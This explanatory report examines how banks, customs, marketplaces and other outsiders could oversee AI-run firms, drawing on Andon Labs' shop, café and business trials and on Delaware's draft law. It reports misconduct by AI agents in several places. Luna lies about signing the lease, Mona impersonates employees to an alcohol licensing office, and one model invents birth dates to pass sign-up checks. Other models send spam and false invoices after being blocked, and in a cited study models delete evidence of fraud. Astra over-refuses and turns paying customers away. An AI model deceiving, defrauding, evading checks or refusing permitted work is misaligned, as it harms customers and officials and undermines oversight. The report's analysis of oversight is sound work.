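# Outside checks on firms run almost entirely by AI

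## What an automated firm still needs from the outside world

An automated firm is a business in which AI systems and machines do the purchasing, production, sales and administration, with few or no employees. It is run by AI agents, which are AI systems that act towards a goal over time without a person approving each step. Such firms barely exist yet, though Andon Labs has AI agents running a shop, a café and some online businesses, and Delaware has a draft law for AI-run companies. Who could oversee them is already a practical question, because much of the oversight in an ordinary firm comes from its employees. Without employees, oversight falls to outsiders that the firm has to deal with anyway, such as banks, customs offices, insurers and power companies. These outsiders have hardly dealt with automated firms, so nearly all the evidence on how well they oversee firms comes from ordinary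 ones.

A firm's value chain is the sequence of activities that turns what it buys into something a customer pays for. It includes ordering, making, storing, selling, delivering and handling complaints, alongside payments and bookkeeping. *Beware of the billion-dollar business with zero employees* (Davis, 2026) lists capital, labour, supplies, distribution and a legal entity as things a new enterprise typically has to obtain before these activities can start. Each comes from a market with rules, most of which national governments write. Davis, a management scholar, thinks firms without employees will eventually exist. Such firms will probably depend on more outsiders than firms with staff do, though. A retailer with no staff, for example, has to pay a warehouse company to store its stock, so outside workers see boxes that only its own employees might otherwise have seen.

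*Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) describes a limiting case, a newsletter run by software that collects articles from the web, mails them to subscribers and takes the payments. The software would keep doing this even if the record of who owned it were lost. Fagan accepts that every corporation today relies on managers' discretion, because circumstances change in ways that nobody can compute in advance, but argues that owners can split off the parts of a business that need little discretion and run them as separate entities. If that is right, the first fully automated firms will each do a narrow range of work.

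### What goes when the people go

An employee whose boss tells them to do something wrong can refuse, or can do it and tell someone later. The largest set of figures on how often this matters comes from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases. Tips exposed 43% of them, nearly three times as many as the next most common method, and 55% of the tips came from employees, so employees' tips exposed roughly 24% of all the cases. But these are frauds against the employer, which wants to hear about them. A firm that cheats its customers or the tax office usually doesn't want its employees to report it.

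For frauds by the firm itself, the better evidence is *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009), which traced who first exposed 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees did so in 17% of cases, auditors in 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US regulator of share markets, in 7%. The paper's explanation is that employees come across the relevant facts in their ordinary work, while a securities regulator or a lawyer has to go looking for them. Money also matters. In health care, where frauds are often against the government and US law gives an informer 15 to 30% of what the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, against 14% in other industries. Of all the employees in the study who gave their names, 82% said that they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or seen their duties change significantly.

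Some of the frauds in that 17% would still come out another way in a firm without staff, perhaps later, so the figure is not the share that would stay hidden. Detection was also poor under the old system. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates that only a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times. It bases this on the frauds that emerged when former clients of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen came under extra scrutiny after the firm collapsed.

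Managers are also a check, because investigators can question them and courts can jail them. Benedict (2025), in *What if Organizations Ran Themselves?*, argues that most regulators assume they can identify whoever made a decision and hold that person to account within their own jurisdiction. An organisation that runs itself would leave them with "no CEO to question". This seems too strong for a registered company with a known owner, who can still go to prison. But the company no longer has managers under the owner, and if an AI agent commits fraud, an owner who gave it only a profit target may be able to say truthfully that nobody ordered it.

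There is some evidence that people use this distance. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes experiments in which participants earned more for reporting higher die rolls. When they reported the rolls themselves, 95% were honest. When they instead set a machine's goal on a scale from accuracy to profit, 12 to 16% were honest. The stakes were small and nobody's business depended on the result, but the instruction resembles the one an automated firm's owner would give.

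Auditors do part of their work by talking to people. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of US listed companies, and the steps in its *AS 2110* include asking management and others in the company about the risk of misstated accounts. An earlier version of the rule suggested asking employees at different levels of authority, since they might know more or be able to back up what management had said. An auditor can also question an AI agent, and its logs may be more complete than any bookkeeper's memory. But all the answers come from systems that one owner set up, so the auditor has no independent witness in the firm to confirm them.

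Some AI agents refuse orders to cover up wrongdoing, but many comply. In *I must delete the evidence*, Rivasseau (2026) had 16 language models monitor staff messages at an invented company, with instructions to obey the chief executive and protect profits. The messages showed that an employee had found evidence of fraud, confronted the chief executive and ended up bleeding in the basement. The chief executive then told the model to delete that employee's messages. Over ten runs each, twelve of the models deleted them at least half the time, including seven that did so every time. Four never did, and one of those, GPT-5.2, tried to get help in all ten runs. This is a single scenario, and the models date from January 2026 or earlier. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development reports that in its own tests, which used even older models, GPT-4 followed fully dishonest instructions 93% of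 the time in a die-roll task, compared with 42% for human agents. In a tax game, GPT-4 did so 61% of the time and humans 26%.

Newer models may well refuse more often, but an owner who wants obedience can still test sixteen models in an afternoon and keep the one that obeys, which nobody can do with the staff of an accounts department.

### Seeing and refusing

Lawyers have thought for decades about making outsiders responsible for what a firm does. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should impose liability on parties who are not the main wrongdoers or beneficiaries but might be able to prevent the misconduct, such as accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. Here, a gatekeeper is any bank, insurer, laboratory, agent or agency that controls something the firm needs. A gatekeeper that has to pay for the harm its client does has a reason to turn the client away,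 and the client cannot continue without what the gatekeeper controls.

This works only under fairly demanding conditions. Penalties aimed at the wrongdoer must be failing, the gatekeeper's own commercial interest must be too weak to make it act unprompted, and the gatekeeper must be able to stop the misconduct reliably and at a reasonable cost. An automated firm with a hidden owner easily meets the first condition. The second is common because, as *Reluctant Guardians* (2015) points out, gatekeepers exist mainly to sell services for a fee, not to detect misconduct. Gatekeepers vary a great deal in how reliably they can stop misconduct and at what cost.

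Gatekeepers vary partly because some can only watch. An observation point is a place outside the firm where someone else necessarily learns something about what the firm does. A chokepoint is an observation point that can also refuse the firm something it needs. The distinction follows *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019), a political science paper about states rather than firms. The paper starts from the premise that global networks tend to concentrate on a few hubs. A state with authority over a hub can collect the information that passes through it (the panopticon effect) or cut others off from it (the chokepoint effect).

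Being able to observe what passes through a hub does not bring the power to cut others off from it. The United States and its allies, so long as they agree, can do both with SWIFT, the messaging service through which banks arrange international transfers. With the internet, the United States can oblige the companies at the centre to hand over information, but Farrell and Newman find that it has no domestic institutions for cutting other states out of the network. Whether a hub is a chokepoint therefore depends on law at least as much as on how the network is built, and a legislature could turn an observation point into a chokepoint, or the reverse.

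Watching a firm is still useful if the watcher can tell someone with the power to act. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017) examines a proposal to require gatekeepers to report clients they suspect of wrongdoing, modeled on anti-money-laundering rules. Gatekeepers would fulfill this duty by reporting and would not have to disrupt the suspected wrongdoing, but their existing liability would still apply.

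### One electric heater

Suppose an automated firm imports electric heaters into the United States. The details below are ordinary assumptions about how such a business would run. One person put up the money and looks at the balance once a month. AI agents chose the product, found a factory in China, ordered 2,000 heaters and wrote the online listing. The firm rents everything else it needs. The table follows one heater, roughly in order. The registered agent in the first row is the person or firm that a company must name to receive legal papers. The acquiring bank accepts card payments for a merchant.

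| Outside body | What it learns | Can it stop the sale? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company registry and registered agent | The firm's name and an address for legal papers | The registry can reject the filing and the agent can resign; neither hears about the heater |
| Tax office | Who applied for the tax number; later, total sales | Hardly ever, because the figures arrive after the sale |
| Bank | Who stands behind the account; every payment in and out | Yes, by freezing or closing the account |
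| Computing and AI providers | How much the firm uses; possibly what its agents are doing | Yes, along with everything else the firm does |
| Factory | Design, quantity, price, destination | It can decline the order, but another factory will probably take it |
| Test laboratory | How a sample behaves when it overheats or falls over | Yes, if the marketplace wants a test report |
| Insurer | The product, expected sales, past claims | Yes, if the marketplace or the warehouse insists on cover |
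| Shipping line | Declared contents, weight, sender, receiver | It can refuse the container |
| Customs | Declared type, value and origin; the heater itself, if an officer opens the box | Yes, by holding or seizing the goods |
| Warehouse | Boxes, stock levels, returns | Yes, by refusing to store or dispatch |
| Online marketplace | Listing, price, reviews, complaints | Yes, by taking down the listing |
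| Acquiring bank | Amount, date, later disputes | Yes, by refusing the firm's card payments |
| Parcel carrier | The buyer's address, the weight | It can refuse the parcel, but seldom knows what is inside |
| Buyer | Whether the heater works, and whether it scorches the carpet | Only by not buying; afterwards, by complaining |
| Product safety regulator | Nothing, until someone reports a fire | No, though it can pursue a recall |

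The table leaves out the electricity company because the firm doesn't deal with it directly. The firm uses power through the warehouse and somebody else's data centre, and the utility bills their operators. That would change if the firm ran its own machines.

Many of these bodies could stop the sale, but each sees only a small part of it. If the factory switches to a cheaper thermostat after the laboratory has tested its sample, the laboratory does not see the new heater, customs receives a declaration that is still accurate, and the bank processes a slightly smaller payment to the same supplier. In an ordinary importing business, a purchasing manager might connect the lower price with the test report and ask what had changed. In the automated firm, only the AI agents have both pieces of information. *Multiple Gatekeepers* describes a version of this problem in US securities law, where companies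 use several gatekeepers for most transactions and the division of work among them leaves gaps.

The marketplace comes closest to a full view because it has the listing, complaints and returns in one place, but it has less reason to use this information than one might expect. *Foundations for Platform Liability* (Spier and Van Loo, 2025) observes that online platforms almost entirely escape liability for the bad actors who use them, including sellers of deadly products. Sometimes the platform cannot even identify the seller. In the US case *Oberdorf v. Amazon*, neither the injured buyer nor Amazon could find the company that sold the product.

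An automated firm's buyers and suppliers are still people or employ people. In the ACFE's figures, customers gave 21% of tips and vendors 11%, and their tips together exposed about 14% of all cases. Automating a firm would therefore leave a fair amount of fraud detection in place, if buyers or suppliers could notice the frauds it might commit.

If the firm sells an app that schedules a household's heating instead of selling heaters, it no longer needs the factory, laboratory, shipping line, customs, warehouse or parcel carrier. It probably doesn't need the insurer either, since nobody insists on cover, and the product safety regulator has little left to regulate. An app store may replace the marketplace, unless the firm sells from its own website. The firm still deals with the registry, the tax office, its bank, the computing and AI providers, the acquiring bank and the buyer. But there is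 no longer a physical product that someone could inspect or impound. The remaining bodies deal in records, money and computing, which are easier to move to another country than a container of heaters.

### Five questions to ask of each point

1. Can the firm do without this point? The app seller does without customs. Payments are harder to avoid. Denton, in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog that gives the author's own views, argues that an AI system without access to finance cannot at present act on a meaningful scale. Cryptocurrency weakens the point, but Denton expects the places where people exchange it for ordinary money to remain usable as checks.

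2. Can it go to another provider or country? A refusal means little if the next bank says yes. Farrell and Newman exclude from their theory goods that many suppliers sell and that need no shared network, and heater factories look like a case of that. Card networks do not.

3. What does the point see? A laboratory sees a sample, customs mostly sees a description, and an acquiring bank sees an amount. A firm can pass every one of these checks honestly and still sell a dangerous heater.

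4. Can it refuse, and how fast? A marketplace can take down a listing the same day. A recall starts when the heaters are already in people's bedrooms. Speed matters more with an automated firm, whose agents can go on taking orders all night. Denton suggests giving authorities powers in advance to cut off agents in high-risk situations, and capping what an agent's account can spend.

5. Does a human look, or has the gatekeeper automated its own check? In the cases that Dyck and colleagues collected, employees and industry regulators did well because the facts crossed their desks while they were doing something else. If a bank's software opens the account and watches the payments, the same facts arrive but no employee is there to find them odd. A good AI reviewer might notice more than a tired clerk would. What happens next depends on what the bank has told it to do about a customer who pays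 fees.

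## The AI-run shop, café and online businesses of Andon Labs

Andon Labs is a San Francisco start-up with about ten employees that wants to show the public what AI systems can do. In 2026 it opened a shop and a café managed by AI agents, and at the end of November it had three AI models start fifteen online businesses. The shop and the café have human staff, so neither is strictly an automated firm. But in each, an agent does the ordering, the hiring and most of the correspondence, so we can see where the agent got stuck and a person had to step in.

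### The shop in San Francisco

Andon Market sells granola, candles, board games and books in Cow Hollow, an upscale neighbourhood. An AI agent called Luna manages the shop, and it ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 when the shop opened in April 2026. Luna chose the stock, haggled with suppliers, bought an internet connection from AT&T and signed the shop up for rubbish collection and a security system. Customers pick up a corded phone, tell Luna what they are buying and pay by card on an iPad. The fullest account of how the shop works is *AI is the boss at this retail store. What could go wrong?*, an April 2026 NBC News article copied on NBC News Clone.

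People at Andon Labs had to open Luna's bank and email accounts, and they still approve significant purchases. Co-founder Lukas Petersson told NBC that Luna has "full financial autonomy" up to a cap of about $100,000, which seems to conflict with the approvals. Luna can probably spend small amounts freely and has to ask about large ones. According to an SFGate reporter quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), the shop's $100,000 had fallen to $60,000 by September.

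blooloop's *Andon Market* reports, based on the company's launch post, that Andon Labs also signed the three-year lease before handing the space over to Luna. But Luna told NBC by email that it handled the full business, including "signing the lease". Leah Stamm, the Andon Labs employee who dealt with Luna most during the set-up, said this was a lie and that some of the documents "legally require a wet signature and a notary".

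Stamm may be overstating what the law requires. California accepts electronic signatures on most contracts, including leases, so it may have been the landlord who required an ink signature and a notary. The law does require a tenant who can owe the rent, meaning a person or a company, and an AI agent is neither. Similarly, an agent could fill in the application for a bank account, but the bank has to verify the identity of a customer that exists in law, presumably Andon Labs in this case.

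Luna wrote the job advertisements, received over 100 applications, interviewed around 20 people by video call and picked two. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay. In August, Luna decided to dismiss a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that someone first had to remind Luna of the lateness policy, which it had written and forgotten. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that people then reviewed the decision and carried it out.

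Outsiders often didn't know they were dealing with an AI. Luna kept its camera off during the interviews and chose to tell applicants that it was an AI only if they asked. The artist who painted the shop's mural didn't know at first either, and told NBC that the experience "felt a bit like a scam" until they confronted Luna about it, though they still finished the job. A painter loses little this way, but a supplier or an official could make the same mistake, because someone who receives an ordinary email from an ordinary-looking business has no particular reason to check who wrote it.

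### The café in Stockholm

Andon Café is in Vasastan, a quiet district of Stockholm, and its manager is Mona, an agent that runs on Google's Gemini. The work was divided much as it was in San Francisco. Andon Labs secured the lease and put up the starting capital, and Mona then applied for permits and signed a three-year electricity contract, according to Qahwa World's *Sweden Experiments With a Café Run by an AI Manager*. The coffee news site Sprudge reports that Mona's work also included the internet contract and permits for food handling and outdoor seating.

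A Swedish café has to deal with several authorities. *Checklist for starting a restaurant, cafe, food truck or other food service*, on the Swedish government's business website verksamt.se, lists alcohol, tobacco, outdoor terraces, signs and camera surveillance among the things that may each need separate steps. The Northern Voices' *When Your Boss Is a Bot* notes that food businesses must register before they open and can face sanctions if they don't, so the café had to register with the food authority. But if Mona really did handle this paperwork, the duty to register does not by itself ensure that a human is involved. The authority learns the café's address and which company is responsible for it, but not necessarily that an AI agent wrote the application.

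Electronic identity is more likely to require a human. Many public and private services in Sweden ask users to log in with BankID, an electronic identity that banks issue to people with a Swedish personal identity number. Mona cannot have one, so when a form requires BankID, a person has to log in or Mona has to find another route, such as email. The claims that Mona secured the permits could still be true if Mona drafted the applications and a person submitted some of them.

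Email lets an agent contact an office without logging in, but it also lets the agent pretend to be someone else. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona posed as Andon Labs employees when it wrote to the alcohol licensing department. This especially mattered because an alcohol licence is supposed to depend on who will run the business. A phone call to the supposed sender would probably have exposed the deception, which is a reason for offices to make such calls when an application matters.

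Mona's mistakes with stock are better known. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' post about them. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. The baristas displayed the oddest purchases to customers on a shelf they named the Hall of Shame. PYMNTS lists 6,000 napkins and 3,000 nitrile gloves among these, and reports that Mona placed ten orders with one supplier in 48 hours, wasting $106 on delivery fees.

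Both the suppliers and the baristas could see these orders. The supplier that received ten orders in two days had fairly clear evidence that something was wrong with its customer, but it also earned a delivery fee on each order. The baristas, unlike the suppliers, knew that the café had no stove, and if the café had run without them, the eggs would have gone bad.

### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

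Andon Labs' third trial, *Make Me a Million-Bench* (MMM-Bench), had no shop staff. AI models thought up their own businesses and competed to make the most profit from real customers. Andon Labs published the results on 5 December 2026. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the set-up. Three models started five businesses each, with $1,000 per business, and ran them for 77 hours from 30 November. Every business got a US bank account, a debit card, online card payments through Stripe, web hosting, email, a browser and the ability to create further agents. The rules banned unsolicited messages to potential customers and required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours.

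All 15 businesses lost money, $2,742 in total, and that leaves out the cost of running the models.

| Model | Sales | Average loss per business | What it did at sign-up pages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0 | $89 | Refused to accept websites' terms of service for a business |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 11 | $203 | Refused to enter a false birth date |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 1 | $256 | Twice entered made-up birth dates |

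Astra came first by doing very little: it spent $65 per business on advertising, filed 21 requests for human help and read the delivery rule so strictly that it turned paying customers away. Fable's best sellers were same-day funeral programmes and the energy-code reports that builders need for permits. Neon was the most independent of the three and completed tasks that the other models passed to a human. Faisal also writes, though, that the rules allowed no human help. Perhaps the ban covered running the business but allowed some help with tasks such as registration. It is hard to know how much a person was involved in each business.

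Faisal doesn't say whose name the bank accounts were in. It was almost certainly not a model's, because a bank's customer must be a legal person. The holder is probably Andon Labs or a company it controls. If so, the hardest identity check was complete before the test began. The test shows that an AI agent with a bank account can put up a website, advertise and take payments within three days, but it can't show whether an agent could get an account for itself.

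Terms of service were different because the models encountered them while already working. A website's terms are a contract that must bind somebody, and Astra treated accepting them as a decision for a human. Fable objected to inventing a birth date, calling it "a false statement about identity", while Neon made one up and entered it. A birth-date box is meant to establish that a person of a certain age is opening the account, but an agent willing to lie can get past it.

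All 12 sales came through Google Ads. MMM-Bench suggests that the previous section's table of outside bodies for the electric heater should have included a row for advertising. A new, unknown business with no shopfront and no permission to write to strangers has few other ways to find a buyer. If Google had suspended the advertising accounts, the businesses would have kept their bank accounts and websites but sold nothing. Google also sees what each advertisement offers and which page it links to.

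### Why a person had to step in

A person stepped in for three kinds of reason in these trials, and they will not last equally long.

| Why it took a person | Examples | What would remove the need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The law requires a person or company | Tenant on a lease, employer of the staff, holder of a bank account | A change in the law |
| A provider's policy requires a person | Sign-up forms that ask for a birth date; possibly the notary for the lease | A new policy, or an agent that the provider fails to notice |
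| The AI system or its equipment was not good enough | Stock for the café, the forgotten lateness policy, setting up a router | Better models, or robots |

BankID falls between law and policy, since banks decide who can have one and each office decides whether to ask for it.

The steps required by law are the firmest, but they require less human involvement than they might seem to. A landlord needs a party to sue for unpaid rent, which can be a company. Someone has to set up that company and take responsibility for it, but may never need to look at the business again. These steps also tend to come at the beginning. Once a founder has signed a three-year lease and opened the account, and an agent has signed a three-year electricity contract, those arrangements require no further human decisions until the contracts expire. Company law sets the rules on whether a company itself needs a human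 in charge, and Delaware's draft law for AI-run companies would change them.

A provider can keep a policy for as long as it wants, if it can enforce it. The birth-date forms in MMM-Bench had no apparent way to tell an agent from a person. A bank that compares a face with a passport has a much better chance of doing so, although a stand-in, someone paid to appear in place of whoever is really in control, can defeat that check too. Some providers may prefer to accept AI agents as customers, and the card networks are already writing rules for agents that make payments.

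Newer models need less help with steps that earlier ones were too weak to do alone, though progress is uneven. In April, Luna tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan, probably because it could not use the country menu on Taskrabbit, a website for odd jobs. Newer models make this kind of mistake less often. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, models run a vending machine business for a simulated year. GPT-6 Astra ranks first, with an average final balance of $15,515, compared with $10,937 for the older Claude Opus 4.7. The simulation has no landlord or notary, so the score measures only how well the model manages the business.

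Yet the newer GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing in MMM-Bench. Its refusals and its 21 requests for help look more like caution than inability, and developers can train a model to be more or less cautious. Physical work is another exception. Luna booked an engineer to deliver the shop's router and then asked Stamm to be there at eight on a Sunday morning to set it up. A better language model would have given Stamm more notice, but it would still have needed someone in the shop to set up the router.

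Some of the human involvement was Andon Labs' own choice. No law or provider seems to have required it to approve Luna's larger purchases, guarantee the workers' pay or review the dismissal before carrying it out. The founders told the Observer, in *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store*, that they wanted to be first to run such a business "while monitoring every interaction". These precautions are sensible, but an owner with something to hide would leave them out.

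### Less careful owners

Another company's trial suggests what can happen with fewer precautions. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each got $300, an unlocked computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. They ran for 72 hours and earned nothing. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from the discussion site Hacker News and sent them so much spam that one recipient complained in a public thread. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its email providers blocked it. It then used Stripe to invoice strangers for over $12,000 of work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs says it voided all the invoices immediately and disabled the accounts.

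This is the clearest refusal by an outside provider in any of these trials, but it stopped the agent only until it found another channel. The email companies had good evidence that their customer was a spammer, which Stripe presumably lacked when the first invoice went out. The false invoices were worse than the spam because some people pay a bill that looks official. Andon Labs banned unsolicited messages in its own test, MMM-Bench, and so avoided this problem, but that makes the test a poor guide to how an agent behaves when its owner sets no such rule.

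The firms in these trials were also tiny, and none of them hid its owner. A business that has $1,000 and runs for three days will never file a tax return, and it may close before the first customer disputes a card payment. None of the trials tested customs or product safety approval. The landlord, the banks and the payment companies were dealing, directly or indirectly, with a real start-up whose founders give interviews, so they had little reason to refuse it.

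Some of them had reasons to help. The payment company Worldline (2026) published an article advertising that the café takes cards through its terminal. A sign outside the San Francisco shop reads "First AI run store!!!", and Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose in the shop beyond marketing for Andon Labs. That seems a little harsh, since the company has published plenty of embarrassing detail. But publicity probably made things easier. A bank that notices strange payments from a famous experiment can look it up, find the explanation and end its inquiry, but it would not have that reassurance with an unknown company.

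It is also unclear how much the agents really managed. One of the shop's clerks told *IEEE Spectrum*, in an interview quoted by Slashdot, that it was "almost like I'm running the store", with an AI that has a checklist. Luna kept mistaking an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asking the clerk to pick it up. If the clerk is right, the shop is closer to an ordinary small business with an unusual ordering system, and its dealings with outsiders are weaker evidence about firms that have no one on the premises.

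Owners other than Andon Labs may soon provide better evidence. In September 2026 the company announced that it would open Pion to others. It runs its own businesses on this platform, and the MMM-Bench firms also ran on it. Pion gives an agent email, a phone, banking, a browser and secure computing environments, and Andon Labs says it can run any company fully autonomously. For now it is a research preview with a waiting list. The company says it wants to make many more experiments possible, in more kinds of business, than it could run itself.

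Pion would make Andon Labs a gatekeeper for other people's firms. If Andon Labs watches them as closely as it says it watches Luna, it will have their emails, calls and payments in one place. No outside body in the heater example had that much information. Andon Labs could notice that a business was sending invoices to people who had never written to it, and cut off the agent that evening. But an owner who dislikes the supervision can assemble the same tools without Andon Labs, as Bottleneck Labs did with seven Mac minis.

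## Company registration: Delaware's draft law for AI-run companies

Each of Andon Labs' AI-run businesses has an ordinary company behind it, with founders whom a landlord or a court can find. Company law determines whether a company must have such people. In the United States this is mostly state law, and Delaware, the legal home of more than two million companies, matters most. According to Spotlight Delaware, a local news site, these companies' taxes and fees bring in over $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue.

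In June 2026, a Delaware committee that had spent a year studying business uses of AI proposed a new kind of company managed by an AI agent, called an artificial intelligence company (AIC). The 36-page draft is written as a bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware General Assembly, 2026), but no legislator has introduced it. State Representative Cyndie Romer told Spotlight Delaware that the Assembly would not consider it before 2027. Markovic (2026), in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*, reports that the draft has cleared a legislative subcommittee, which is probably the group that wrote it.

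AICs could exist only inside a regulatory sandbox, a temporary programme that lets firms try something new under supervision, exempt from some rules. A Delaware company would apply to a committee with ten voting members, among them the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the Chief Justice. The company would describe what the AI agent will do, what could go wrong and how it would wind the business down, and list the state rules from which it wants an exemption. An agency that administers one of those rules could veto the exemption. The committee would normally have 30 days to decide. If it agreed, the applicant would form an AIC, become its sole member (the draft's word for owner) and have 24 months to run the test. Criminal and consumer protection law would still apply.

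Read literally, the draft bars AICs from doing business with consumers. An AIC may test its business only with a "counterparty", which must be an entity, and the definition of an entity excludes individuals. The heater importer could sell to a hardware chain but not to a household. This restriction may be unintentional, since the draft's supporters don't mention it.

### The humans in the draft

The draft requires a human in three places.

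| Who | Where | What they do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Point of contact | § 8005 | Deals with the sandbox committee for the applicant, which must disclose any convictions, judgments or sanctions against them |
| Member representative | §§ 81-102 and 81-108 | Acts for the owner and receives legal papers |
| Officer, director or managing agent of the registered agent | § 81-109 | Is generally present in a Delaware office during business hours |

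One person could be both the point of contact and the member representative, so the owner's side may need only one human. Anyone who becomes the representative consents to being sued in Delaware, but the draft doesn't make them liable for what the AIC does. They also don't have to own a share, understand the agent or look at the accounts, so a paid stand-in could do the job.

The rules for registered agents are stricter. Each must also serve more than 50 entities that are not AICs, so an owner can't set up an agent just for its own AICs. The registered agent needs a real office and can't rely on mail forwarding. It holds instructions for sending notices to the AI agent, and the member representative's name and contact details, which the public certificate leaves out. The Secretary of State can make rules on how registered agents verify identities, and can ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's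 business court, to bar a registered agent that breaks them. Still, the job is mostly to pass on letters, and a registered agent could do it well for years without learning how any of the companies behaves. If it becomes suspicious and wants to resign, the draft provides for this only when a successor is appointed at the same time.

The owner need not be human. The chapter on AICs allows an individual or a Delaware company to be the member, but only entities can enter the sandbox. As long as the sandbox is the only way to create an AIC, every AIC will belong to another company. The application form must cover the record of that company's "key personnel", but it need not include a question about who owns the company unless the committee adds one.

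An AIC may not be the member of another AIC. But it could presumably own an ordinary company that is, and a chain of such companies might not lead to a person. *Multi-Jurisdictional Legal Identity Assurance for Capability Gating* (2026), a proposal for checking the identity of people, companies and machines, would keep an entity dormant until its chain of control ends in a human or accountable fiduciary. Delaware's committee could apply the same rule under the current draft, which lets it set its own eligibility requirements.

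### Records, and who may read them

Section 81-301 requires the AI agent to keep a signed record of any action it takes. Ordinary companies have no such general duty, and a complete record of a firm's decisions would help an investigator. But an agent that answers customers and adjusts prices may take thousands of actions a day, and the draft doesn't specify what a record must contain. An electronic symbol counts as a signature. The agent also writes the record itself, so it would be responsible for documenting its own deception, as Mona, the café manager, would have been when it posed as Andon Labs employees in its emails.

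Under section 81-303, failing to observe formalities, such as keeping the record, would not by itself be a reason to make the owner pay the AIC's debts, although the state could suspend the AIC for it. The Secretary of State, who would administer the sandbox or appoint someone to do so, could demand any record. The owner would have to report adverse events promptly and keep all records for at least two years after leaving the sandbox.

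Too many records could be as much of a problem as too few. Erik Hoel of Bicameral Labs and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, whose paper Markovic describes, point out that a company's guilt often depends on what its employees intended. In an AI-run company, the evidence of intent would be in reasoning logs that could run to millions or billions of documents. Section 81-103 of the draft partly addresses this by presuming that an AI agent knows whatever it has stored or can work out, and that it intended any consequence a prudent person would have foreseen. The AIC would have to rebut the presumption, so a claimant would not have to find an incriminating line in the logs.

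Section 8011 bars the public from seeing the records that the state collects. The state may share them with other state agencies, federal agencies, foreign supervisors, grand juries and auditors, but not with banks or insurers. An AIC's bank would therefore see the AIC's payments but could not learn from the state that a customer had complained about the AIC or that the agent had malfunctioned. Counterparties get a separate notice before they deal with an AIC. It gives the owner's name, a registration number, the date the test ends and where to complain, and states that Delaware doesn't endorse the business.

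### The owner's shield

The owners of a limited liability company (LLC) can normally lose only what they put in. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the corporate lawyer who was the draft's main author, told Spotlight Delaware that the AIC's protection is "like any limited liability company", but it goes somewhat further. Courts sometimes make an owner pay because the company was merely the owner's instrument or agent. Under section 81-303, that cannot be the sole basis for a claim against an AIC's owner if the AIC was adequately capitalised when it acted. The owner is still liable for using the AIC to commit fraud or wilfully break the law, and for allowing business that they knew or should have known was outside its stated purpose.

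To be adequately capitalised, an AIC must be able to pay its debts as they fall due and have enough capital for its line of business. Its assets must also exceed its liabilities by more than a minimum amount, and it must hold at least that amount in cash or something close to cash. The Secretary of State sets the minimum, and the draft gives no figure.

Suppose the minimum is $50,000, and an AIC has $200,000 in assets and no debts. Its heaters burn down a customer's warehouse, and it owes $2 million. If a court accepts that $200,000 was enough for a heater business, the AIC was adequately capitalised when it sold the heaters, and the owner remains shielded from its debts. But section 81-402 requires the owner to keep adding money so that the AIC stays adequately capitalised, which would now take more than $1.85 million, and section 81-403 lets a creditor enforce that duty. The warehouse company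 could apparently recover its whole loss from the owner this way. Yet section 81-303 frees the owner from liability for the AIC's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise", so a court would have to decide which section prevails.

Critics disagree about what is wrong with the shield. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Financial Times that it looked too generous and lacked a developed justification. Jenkins's *Alternative Entities* (2026) reports that Ann Lipton, who writes on the Business Law Prof Blog, doubts that it would protect owners at all. They could both be right. An owner with money could not be sure of the shield, because the clauses conflict. But if the owner is a company with no assets, a duty to add capital is worthless, and the victim gets only what the AIC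 has left. The applicant must prove that it is adequately capitalised when it applies, but it can pay the money out later. The draft allows insurance but doesn't require it, although compulsory cover could serve the same purpose as capital.

### Shutting an AIC down

The draft gives the state much more power over an AIC than a registry has over an ordinary company. Under section 8005, the applicant must swear that it has the technical and operational ability to terminate its AI agent at the end of the test, or sooner if the state orders it. It must also describe its emergency measures for stopping unauthorised activity. The committee must judge whether the plan is sufficient, but no clause requires anyone to try shutting the agent down before the business opens.

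Section 8009 lets the Secretary of State suspend an owner's participation immediately, and order the AIC dissolved, if there are reasonable grounds to believe that the owner has broken the rules or is about to. The grounds include conduct "contrary to public policy or harmful to the interests of this State". An owner can appeal to the sandbox committee, but the Secretary of State chairs it and no court reviews its decision. Legitimate businesses may dislike such broad discretion, but it is useful for overseeing a firm whose agents work all night, because an official could act the same day without proving anything to a judge.

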